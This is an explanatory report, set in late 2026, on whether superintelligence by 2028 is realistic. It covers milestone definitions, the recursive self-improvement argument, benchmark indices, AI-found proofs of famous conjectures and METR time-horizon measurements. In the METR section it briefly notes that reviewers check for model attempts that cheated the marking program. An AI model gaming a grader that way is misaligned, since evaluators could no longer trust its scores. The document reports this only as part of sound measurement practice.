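# Is superintelligence by 2028 realistic? The technical evidence for and against

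## What would count as superintelligence by 2028?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, from diagnosing rare diseases to planning a military campaign. No such system exists as of December 2026, but some people who build or study AI expect one within about two years. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI models, wrote in September that AI would surpass people in every field by the end of 2027 or, at the latest, by 2028 (Jin, 2026, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in November that AI was about as likely as not to match top experts at nearly everything before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gives no date but says humanity is "on the eve of the singularity",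 a point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

Others reject the near date. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own AI company, considers large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, a dead end. Karthik Tadepalli's *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) disputes the AI Futures Project's forecast but leaves 2028 open.

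These people are forecasting different things, and the differences are large enough to outweigh most of the evidence. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans "in every possible task" but 2116 for when all human occupations would become fully automatable, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). A machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so most of that 69-year gap must come from the wording. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition can also double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

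### From the average worker to superintelligence

The lowest useful threshold is AI that matches an average worker. Such a system could process insurance claims, keep a small firm's books and answer customers' complaints about as well as a typical employee. People often call something like this "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but some use the term for much more capable systems, so the AI Futures Project has largely dropped it. AI at this level would upend the labour market even if it did not surpass any leading specialist.

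The next level is AI that replaces programmers, which the AI Futures Project calls an Automated Coder. Under the test in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI reaches this level when the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An Automated Coder could write, test and debug the software for a new training run and keep it working for months, but people would still decide which training runs were worth doing.

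A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) takes over that decision as well. Lifland and colleagues set the threshold at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding, a SAR has research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. If a model's test scores dipped unexpectedly, a SAR could judge whether investigating the dip was worth a week of expensive computing time, design the experiment, and use the result to decide what to try next.

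Even the definition of a SAR has changed. In the AI Futures Project's earlier work, a SAR had to equal a company's best researchers made 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. In the group's December 2025 version, it only has to match the best researchers, so old and new SAR forecasts are about different systems. OpenAI's target is lower than either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. It could meet that target and still be some way from superintelligence.

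SAR concerns one profession, while top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work, including tax law, structural engineering, drug chemistry and film editing. The AI Futures Project made this testable with a thought experiment in which the system is placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, which excludes work such as plumbing and nursing. It need not do all these jobs at once, since there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

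Superintelligence lies beyond that. The same group's version requires a gap between the AI and the best human twice as large as the gap between the best human and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. For the narrower case of a superintelligent AI researcher, the group gives a formula. Let *s* be the number of standard deviations by which a researcher stands above the median researcher at the company. Then the AI must satisfy

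*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median human)].

If the best human researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be 9 above. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion would reach that level, so the group has to imagine drawing researchers from endless parallel Earths. Nobody could run this as a test, but it shows how large the gap can be between "as good as the best" and "much better than the best". A superintelligent chemist would be so far ahead that even prize-winning chemists could not keep up.

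Writers often treat these last two milestones as one. Tadepalli, for example, takes the AI Futures Project's forecast of TED-AI as a forecast of superintelligence, which is fair shorthand only if superintelligence quickly follows TED-AI.

Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, instead asks what would happen to a field if the people left. She notes that farming would still collapse completely, because tractors multiply what farmers produce but till nothing by themselves. Her first threshold, adequacy, comes when machines alone can make any progress in a field, even with great difficulty. Parity comes when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people. Supremacy comes when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders the computer. Before the evidence of November 2026 came out, Cotra estimated a gap of roughly three years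 between adequacy and supremacy in AI research alone. Two people who agreed with her whole forecast could therefore give dates three years apart for "automated AI research", depending on which threshold they meant.

### Which date?

The date at issue is 31 December 2028, the natural reading of "by the end of 2028". But much of the recent argument concerns "before 2028", which means by 31 December 2027. From early December 2026, the later deadline is about 25 months away and the earlier one about 13, so the extra year nearly doubles the time available. It matters even more to anyone who expects progress to accelerate, because the second year would then bring more progress than the first. Musk's "by 2028" could mean either date, but he offers it as the later alternative to the end of 2027, so he presumably means sometime in 2028.

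The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* clarifies that these dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or industry deliberately slowing it. The milestones concern what a system could do, not its effect on the economy. Superintelligence by 2028 would therefore be true if such a system existed inside one company's data centre on the last day of that year, even if it had not yet replaced any workers.

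### How current systems are made and used

A large language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set most of them in pretraining. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With enough text, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of them help it predict the next token.

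According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), LeCun says a typical training set contains about 20 trillion tokens, and that 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A person would need thousands of years to read that much text. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, nearly 70 times as much as for GPT-3.

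Pretraining alone produces a model that is skilled at imitating text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for getting things right. The developer collects many checkable tasks, meaning tasks where a program can quickly test for success, such as writing software that must pass its tests or a proof that a computer can verify. The model attempts each task many times, the program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, so the model can find methods that no person wrote down. However, much valuable work, such as deciding which scientific question to pursue, has no quick test. Companies began to expand reinforcement learning greatly in 2024, which the AI Futures Project considers a plausible reason why AI progress has since sped up.

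After training, a developer can get better answers from a model without changing its weights by using more computation on each answer. The model can write out pages of working before giving a final answer, trying different approaches and correcting errors along the way. Or many copies can attempt the problem while a checking program picks the best result. What a model can do therefore depends partly on how much computation someone will pay for, which is why the definition of TED-AI includes a limit on chips.

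An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The program gives the model a goal and a list of things it may do, such as search the web, edit a file or run code. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next command. The loop can go on for hours. An agent can also start other agents, give them parts of the job and leave notes for them in files. In ordinary use the model's weights stay fixed, so an agent's only memory of the job is the text it has kept. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour.

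### The case for 2028 as a chain

Nobody needs to suppose that engineers will build a superintelligence directly. The usual argument is that they will build AI that is good at AI research, and that this AI will do the rest. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave it its best-known form in the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. (They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later.) Broken into steps, it runs like this:

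1. AI does research tasks well. Coding comes first and research taste later. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

2. AI therefore speeds up AI research. A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects, defending the argument of *AI 2027*, guessed that unassisted humans might need about five years to get from automated coding to automated research. If AI made the whole process five times faster, those years would fit into one. But a researcher who works five times faster does not make AI improve five times faster, because experiments still need computing power, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. The main evidence on how far this step has already gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the company that makes the Claude models.

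3. The speed-up compounds. Better AI does better research, which produces better AI. For progress to keep accelerating on this loop alone, each doubling of capability has to take less time than the one before, even though the easy discoveries go first. People call the result an intelligence explosion, or recursive self-improvement.

4. The resulting skill extends to all other intellectual work. An AI that excels at AI research has to become, or has to build, one that excels at law, medicine, engineering and the rest. Tadepalli identifies this step from SAR to TED-AI as the one that people with later dates usually dispute. It is also where the AI Futures Project's model is thinnest: the group describes its own conversion of research ability into general ability as very rough.

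5. Chips, power and money suffice. The computing power available for training and experiments has grown quickly for years, and the AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that limits on chip production, energy or investment will slow that growth soon.

The argument requires all five steps to happen within 25 months, so it fails if any one of them fails or comes too late. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance of all five at about 33% (0.8^5). The steps are related, though, because AI with better research taste would both speed up research more and compound more strongly, so the combined probability could be well above 33%. Even so, someone can consistently find each step plausible and doubt the conclusion.

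Even if a step in this argument fails, its conclusion could still be true. Superintelligence could also arrive through ordinary progress, as companies train larger models on more tasks and human researchers keep finding improvements at roughly the present rate. Lifland and colleagues tried a version of this for AI research. They extended the recent trend in research taste in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, and still got SAR by the end of 2027. Without an intelligence explosion, though, AI would then have to advance from AI research to everything else at an ordinary pace, on existing chips, in what remained of 2028.

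## What do record benchmark scores and mathematical proofs show?

The argument for superintelligence by 2028 starts from the claim that AI already does research tasks well. The most impressive evidence for that claim comes from benchmark scores and mathematics. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because at first every model fails nearly all the tasks, and a few years later every new model gets nearly all of them right.

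### One scale for 41 benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gets round this by merging scores from 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from education, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Suppose some models have taken tests A and B, and others B and C. Their results on B show how the two groups compare, so Epoch can work out how hard A is relative to C even if no model took both.

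Epoch AI assigns each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. It then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores, assuming that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty (145.4), but a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

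In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. By the formula above, a 14-point gain would take a model from 50% to about 75% on WeirdML, or from 50% to about 95% on ARC-AGI. In November Epoch's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. The best models were then 24 points above GPT-5 after 15 months, compared with about 18 points expected from the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, proposes using the scale to detect such acceleration, but two models are too few to establish a new trend.

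If the best score rose by 14 points a year from here, it would reach about 204 by the end of 2028. Nobody knows what a model with that score could do. Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as an abstract number, and no value on the scale marks superintelligence. The essay *General capability* argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. For example, going from never making scientific breakthroughs to making them occasionally would change the world, while going from occasionally to often might matter less, even if it moved the score more. On that view, a rise of 14 points a year shows that models keep getting better, but not that they are improving steadily at anything people care about.

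Combining benchmark results into a single number makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which they do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models in exactly the same order. Even between benchmarks from different categories, it was 0.68. But people's strengths differ from models'. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and would do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A model can therefore score far above a person on the combined scale and still fail at something that person finds trivial.

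### Leaked answers, easy marking and ceilings

Scores have recently risen fastest on FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Professional mathematicians would struggle with many of these problems, so the rise is real evidence of skill. But a score like this can give the wrong impression in several ways.

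A model may score well on a benchmark by remembering answers it saw in training instead of working them out. Developers train models on much of the public web, where people post benchmark questions and discuss how to solve them. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, asks models to fix real bugs from open-source projects, and the programmers' original fixes are public. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the best-known version, partly because leading models could reproduce some of those fixes from memory.

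Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to mark. Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that a program can compare with the model's. FrontierMath does not test whether a model can decide which questions are worth years of work or notice when a question is badly posed, which mathematicians also have to do. The same bias appears across the field. For example, Epoch publishes separate versions of the ECI for only two subjects, mathematics and software engineering, where marking is easiest. Tasks that are easy to mark are also the easiest to train models on by reinforcement learning, so scores rise fastest on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain and probably overstate progress on the rest.

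Ceilings, by contrast, hide progress. The top score on FrontierMath is 94%, so no future model can improve on it by more than 6 points, however much better it is. ARC-AGI has even less room. By Epoch's formula, a model with an ECI of 169 should score 99.3% on it and a model with an ECI of 174 should score 99.8%, so a lucky guess or two could reverse their order. WeirdML scores rise more gradually with ECI, so that benchmark still separates the two models, with predicted scores of 87% and 91%. Epoch includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, and as models improve, their ranking depends on fewer benchmarks.

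### The proofs of November 2026

Open problems in mathematics avoid two of these weaknesses, because no proof exists yet to be leaked and there is no maximum score. In one week of November 2026, AI systems helped settle three of the most famous problems.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains it in plain terms. Treating each whole number *x* as having an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to *n*. The hypothesis is that the true count never differs from this estimate by much more than √*n*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate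 is within roughly a million of that. Alpöge's proof also covers a generalized version, which gives a similar bound for primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers ending in 7.

He published 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Its small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules, so nobody has to trust the author or read the code. People do have to check that the final theorem states the intended result, since the kernel would also accept a proof of a subtly different statement.

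The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both parts the next day. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes further checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files passed, and then so did a much shorter version, about 76,000 lines long, that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had written with Claude.

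Written out in prose, the original would run to about 60,000 pages. (Many articles give a figure of 250,000, which Alpöge later called a joke, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.)

Alpöge contributed substantially to this. He says in the announcement that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the equivalent setting for the full problem (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The argument builds on the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's method for proving a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to "many times over", so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts,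 which carry functions from one system of symmetries to another. Claude proposed the chain's surprising length of √*X* links for a sum of length *X*, and did most of the work from there. Alpöge has written that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

People did much less for the next result. On 23 November Anthropic and, about four hours later, OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that look almost identical. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For an *n*×*n* matrix, the permanent is

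PERM(*A*) = Σ_σ *a*(1, σ(1)) × *a*(2, σ(2)) × … × *a*(*n*, σ(*n*)),

where σ runs over every way of picking one entry from each row and column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the terms. A 20×20 matrix has about 2.4 billion billion terms, but the minus signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps.

Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. VP is, roughly, the class of polynomials that a computer can evaluate with at most *n*^*k* additions and multiplications for some fixed *k*, and the permanent is among the hardest members of the larger class VNP. Anthropic's proof, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, shows that the permanent needs at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) of these operations for some constant *c* above zero. Since *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3)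 eventually outgrows any multiple of log *n*, no fixed *k* is enough. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

An internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI's proof also has a Lean version.

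On 24 November OpenAI released a proof about how fast a computer can multiply two large matrices. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) tells the history. The school method takes about *n*³ multiplications for *n*×*n* matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this to about *n*^2.81, and later work over half a century brought the exponent down to about 2.37. The product has *n*² entries, so the exponent cannot be below 2, and many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be exactly 2. OpenAI's proof puts it at 9/4, which means that doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best possible method, compared with 8 for the school method.

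In October OpenAI published the first half of the result, a method that achieves an exponent of 9/4. Several mathematicians have since re-proved that half in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit procedure. November's paper proves the second half, that no method can do better. If a faster method existed, it could be used repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than the minimum size set by another theorem, so the faster method cannot exist. The Lean version proves that the exponent is 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

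### Are the models repeating what they have read?

The objection that language models are "stochastic parrots", which critics have made since 2021, cannot be true of these proofs. The 2024 essay *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* describes the objection as the claim that models basically repeat a random sample of their training data, weighted by probability. No proof of VP ≠ VNP existed to repeat. On matrix multiplication, a system that echoed what people had written would have favoured an exponent of 2, because many experts believed that was the answer. The computer scientist William Gasarch had thought that the best possible exponent might be 9/4, but in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) he admits that it never occurred to him that anyone, or anything, would prove it.

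A milder objection is that the models only recombine known techniques. The Riemann proof draws heavily on existing number theory, and two days after its release Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, had heard of no new technique in it. The proof is so long that it may take years to establish whether it contains one. One clearer case, among OpenAI's October results, is a proof that five colours are not enough to paint the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always differ in colour. The model showed that any such five-colouring could be turned into a better-behaved one, and then that no better-behaved one exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had at first assumed that the model ran a cleverer version of the computer search behind the previous record. Earlier mathematicians had studied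 similar well-behaved colourings, but nobody had used them to reach a conclusion about all colourings.

Recombining known ideas is a large part of what mathematicians do. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Terence Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should need either new mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected. Todd admits to having expected a larger gap between answering FrontierMath's questions, whose answers someone already knows, and having new insights, but models crossed it within months.

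### From mathematics to everything else

These results don't establish ability at everything, because software can check a mathematical proof, which isn't true of most work. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem on each try. After 5,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%, and Lean will identify any valid proof. If a company had a model write 5,000 business strategies at the same success rate, about five would be good, but the company would have no way to tell which ones.

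People usually hear about the models' successes. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that OpenAI's October release solved 372 open problems, but these were under 10% of the problems OpenAI had tried, so the models must have failed on more than 3,000 others. Solving even a tenth is extraordinary, but a system that failed at the rest would be hard to rely on unless someone could easily discard the failures.

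Mathematicians had also chosen the problems, agreed that they mattered and stated them precisely, in some cases decades ago. This raises the suspicion that AI solves only the famous problems that happen to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, replies that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other result, so nobody can say it was picked afterwards. This is a good answer, but only for that problem. The proof still began with a human expert's idea of where to look, and Gary Marcus's *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) argues that current AI could not have found it alone. But Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites reporting by Quanta Magazine that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so expert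 guidance is often unnecessary once someone has stated the problem.

The best-known open problem in the field is whether P = NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) warns readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Scott Aaronson is less sure, writing in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that a solution could come tomorrow or in a year, and that he has no idea which. A proof would be a huge achievement, but it would reveal little about whether the model that found it could run a hospital.

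Marcus argues more broadly against reading too much into results in mathematics. Alpöge and Claude could build on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that a large community spent years writing. Medicine and business have no comparable library, and no program that can certify a diagnosis or a merger as correct. Yudkowsky draws roughly the same line between what can and can't be checked, but reaches the more alarming conclusion that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

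Whether that holds depends on how much of AI research is like proving theorems. Some of it is. If a model rewrites a training program, engineers can measure within minutes whether the new program runs faster, and the model can try thousands of versions overnight. But the benefits of a new training method may appear only at full scale, after weeks on expensive chips, and no company can afford to run that test thousands of times.

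## How long a task can AI finish by itself?

METR measures AI progress in working time, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index uses arbitrary units. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called this the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Many arguments for superintelligence before 2030 rely on this measure.

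### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer). Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data to a new format, with the rules shown only through examples, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics chips so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster.

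METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person finished in one hour and another in four, the task's length would be √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

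Models then attempt the same tasks as agents, without human help, usually six to eight times each. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check for attempts in which the model cheated the marking program. Models tend to pass the short tasks and fail the long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results. In a research note from March, METR (2026) gives the formula as

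*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))).

This is the same curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Here *p* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope. METR picks the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

If a model has a horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6, the formula gives it a 50% chance at a 12-hour task, an 80% chance at a 1.2-hour task and a 20% chance at a 120-hour task. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, making a task ten times longer lowers the model's odds of success by the same factor whether the original task takes one hour or 12.

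A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is an average across tasks, so a model can reliably pass some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. For long tasks, METR wants each step to depend on the earlier ones, as when debugging a complicated system where every repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

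The people METR times are also new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. By that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer eight hours could take an experienced employee roughly half an hour to an hour and a half.

### From four minutes to 27 hours

GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. When Kwa and colleagues published their paper in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had reached about 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours at the end of 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Cotra (2026) warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

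By then the models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives that model's horizon as "at least 16 hours".

METR released a new set of measurements in November, with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on the harder tasks whose answers a program can check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half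 working days, though *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the new level as about a work week.

The growth rate matters more for 2028 than the latest horizon figure. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal, citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for November 2026. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by 10.

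These figures are not quite consistent. If horizons double every 3.6 months, February's 12 hours should have grown to about 68 hours by November, but METR found 27. The new tasks are harder, which could account for some of the gap. The February figure was also likely too high.

### How reliable are the numbers?

METR's test set has never had many long tasks. In January METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, but only to 31. METR acknowledges that people had completed just five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. For example, two attempts at each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of expert labour.

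With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR tested this on Opus 4.6 by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original estimate was higher because Opus 4.6 had failed a few of these easy tasks. A curve with only two adjustable numbers can fit such failures only by sloping gently everywhere, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. There were no tasks of 50 or 100 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

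The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop occurred because they happen to include several optimisation problems of a kind Opus 4.6 is very good at.

The task lengths are also uncertain. METR reckons that four out of five estimates are within a factor of four of the truth. The tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose length someone overestimated. Correcting for this would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25–40%, though METR puts little weight on the exact figure. With this correction and only the private tasks, the horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes. Growth from there to 27 hours in nine months would mean a doubling about every 3.8 months, which is close to the published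 rate. The two figures come from different tasks, so the match could be partly luck, but it suggests that the jump to 12 hours was the anomaly, not the slower progress afterwards.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on 29 November, reanalyses the human side of the data. METR treats each task's length as known exactly. The reanalysis instead carries the uncertainty through the whole calculation, including for tasks that only one or two people had finished and tasks that nobody had. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, and the confidence intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the true value of November's 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

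The doubling time is so much more reliable because a systematic error affects every model. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. An error that grew with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. In that case, horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

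Another of ErnestScribbler's corrections lengthens the horizons by 28–47%. It accounts for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages even though the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST, the task group that supplied most of the longer tasks, so a 50% success rate is a higher bar than it sounds.

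*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* redefines the horizon as the longest task at which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. By that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by the standard measure over the same period, and models would match people on tasks of all lengths in about 2026 or 2027. But this measure probably overstates the models' abilities relative to people's, because a contractor who gives up on an unfamiliar problem after a day hasn't shown what a motivated employee could do in a month.

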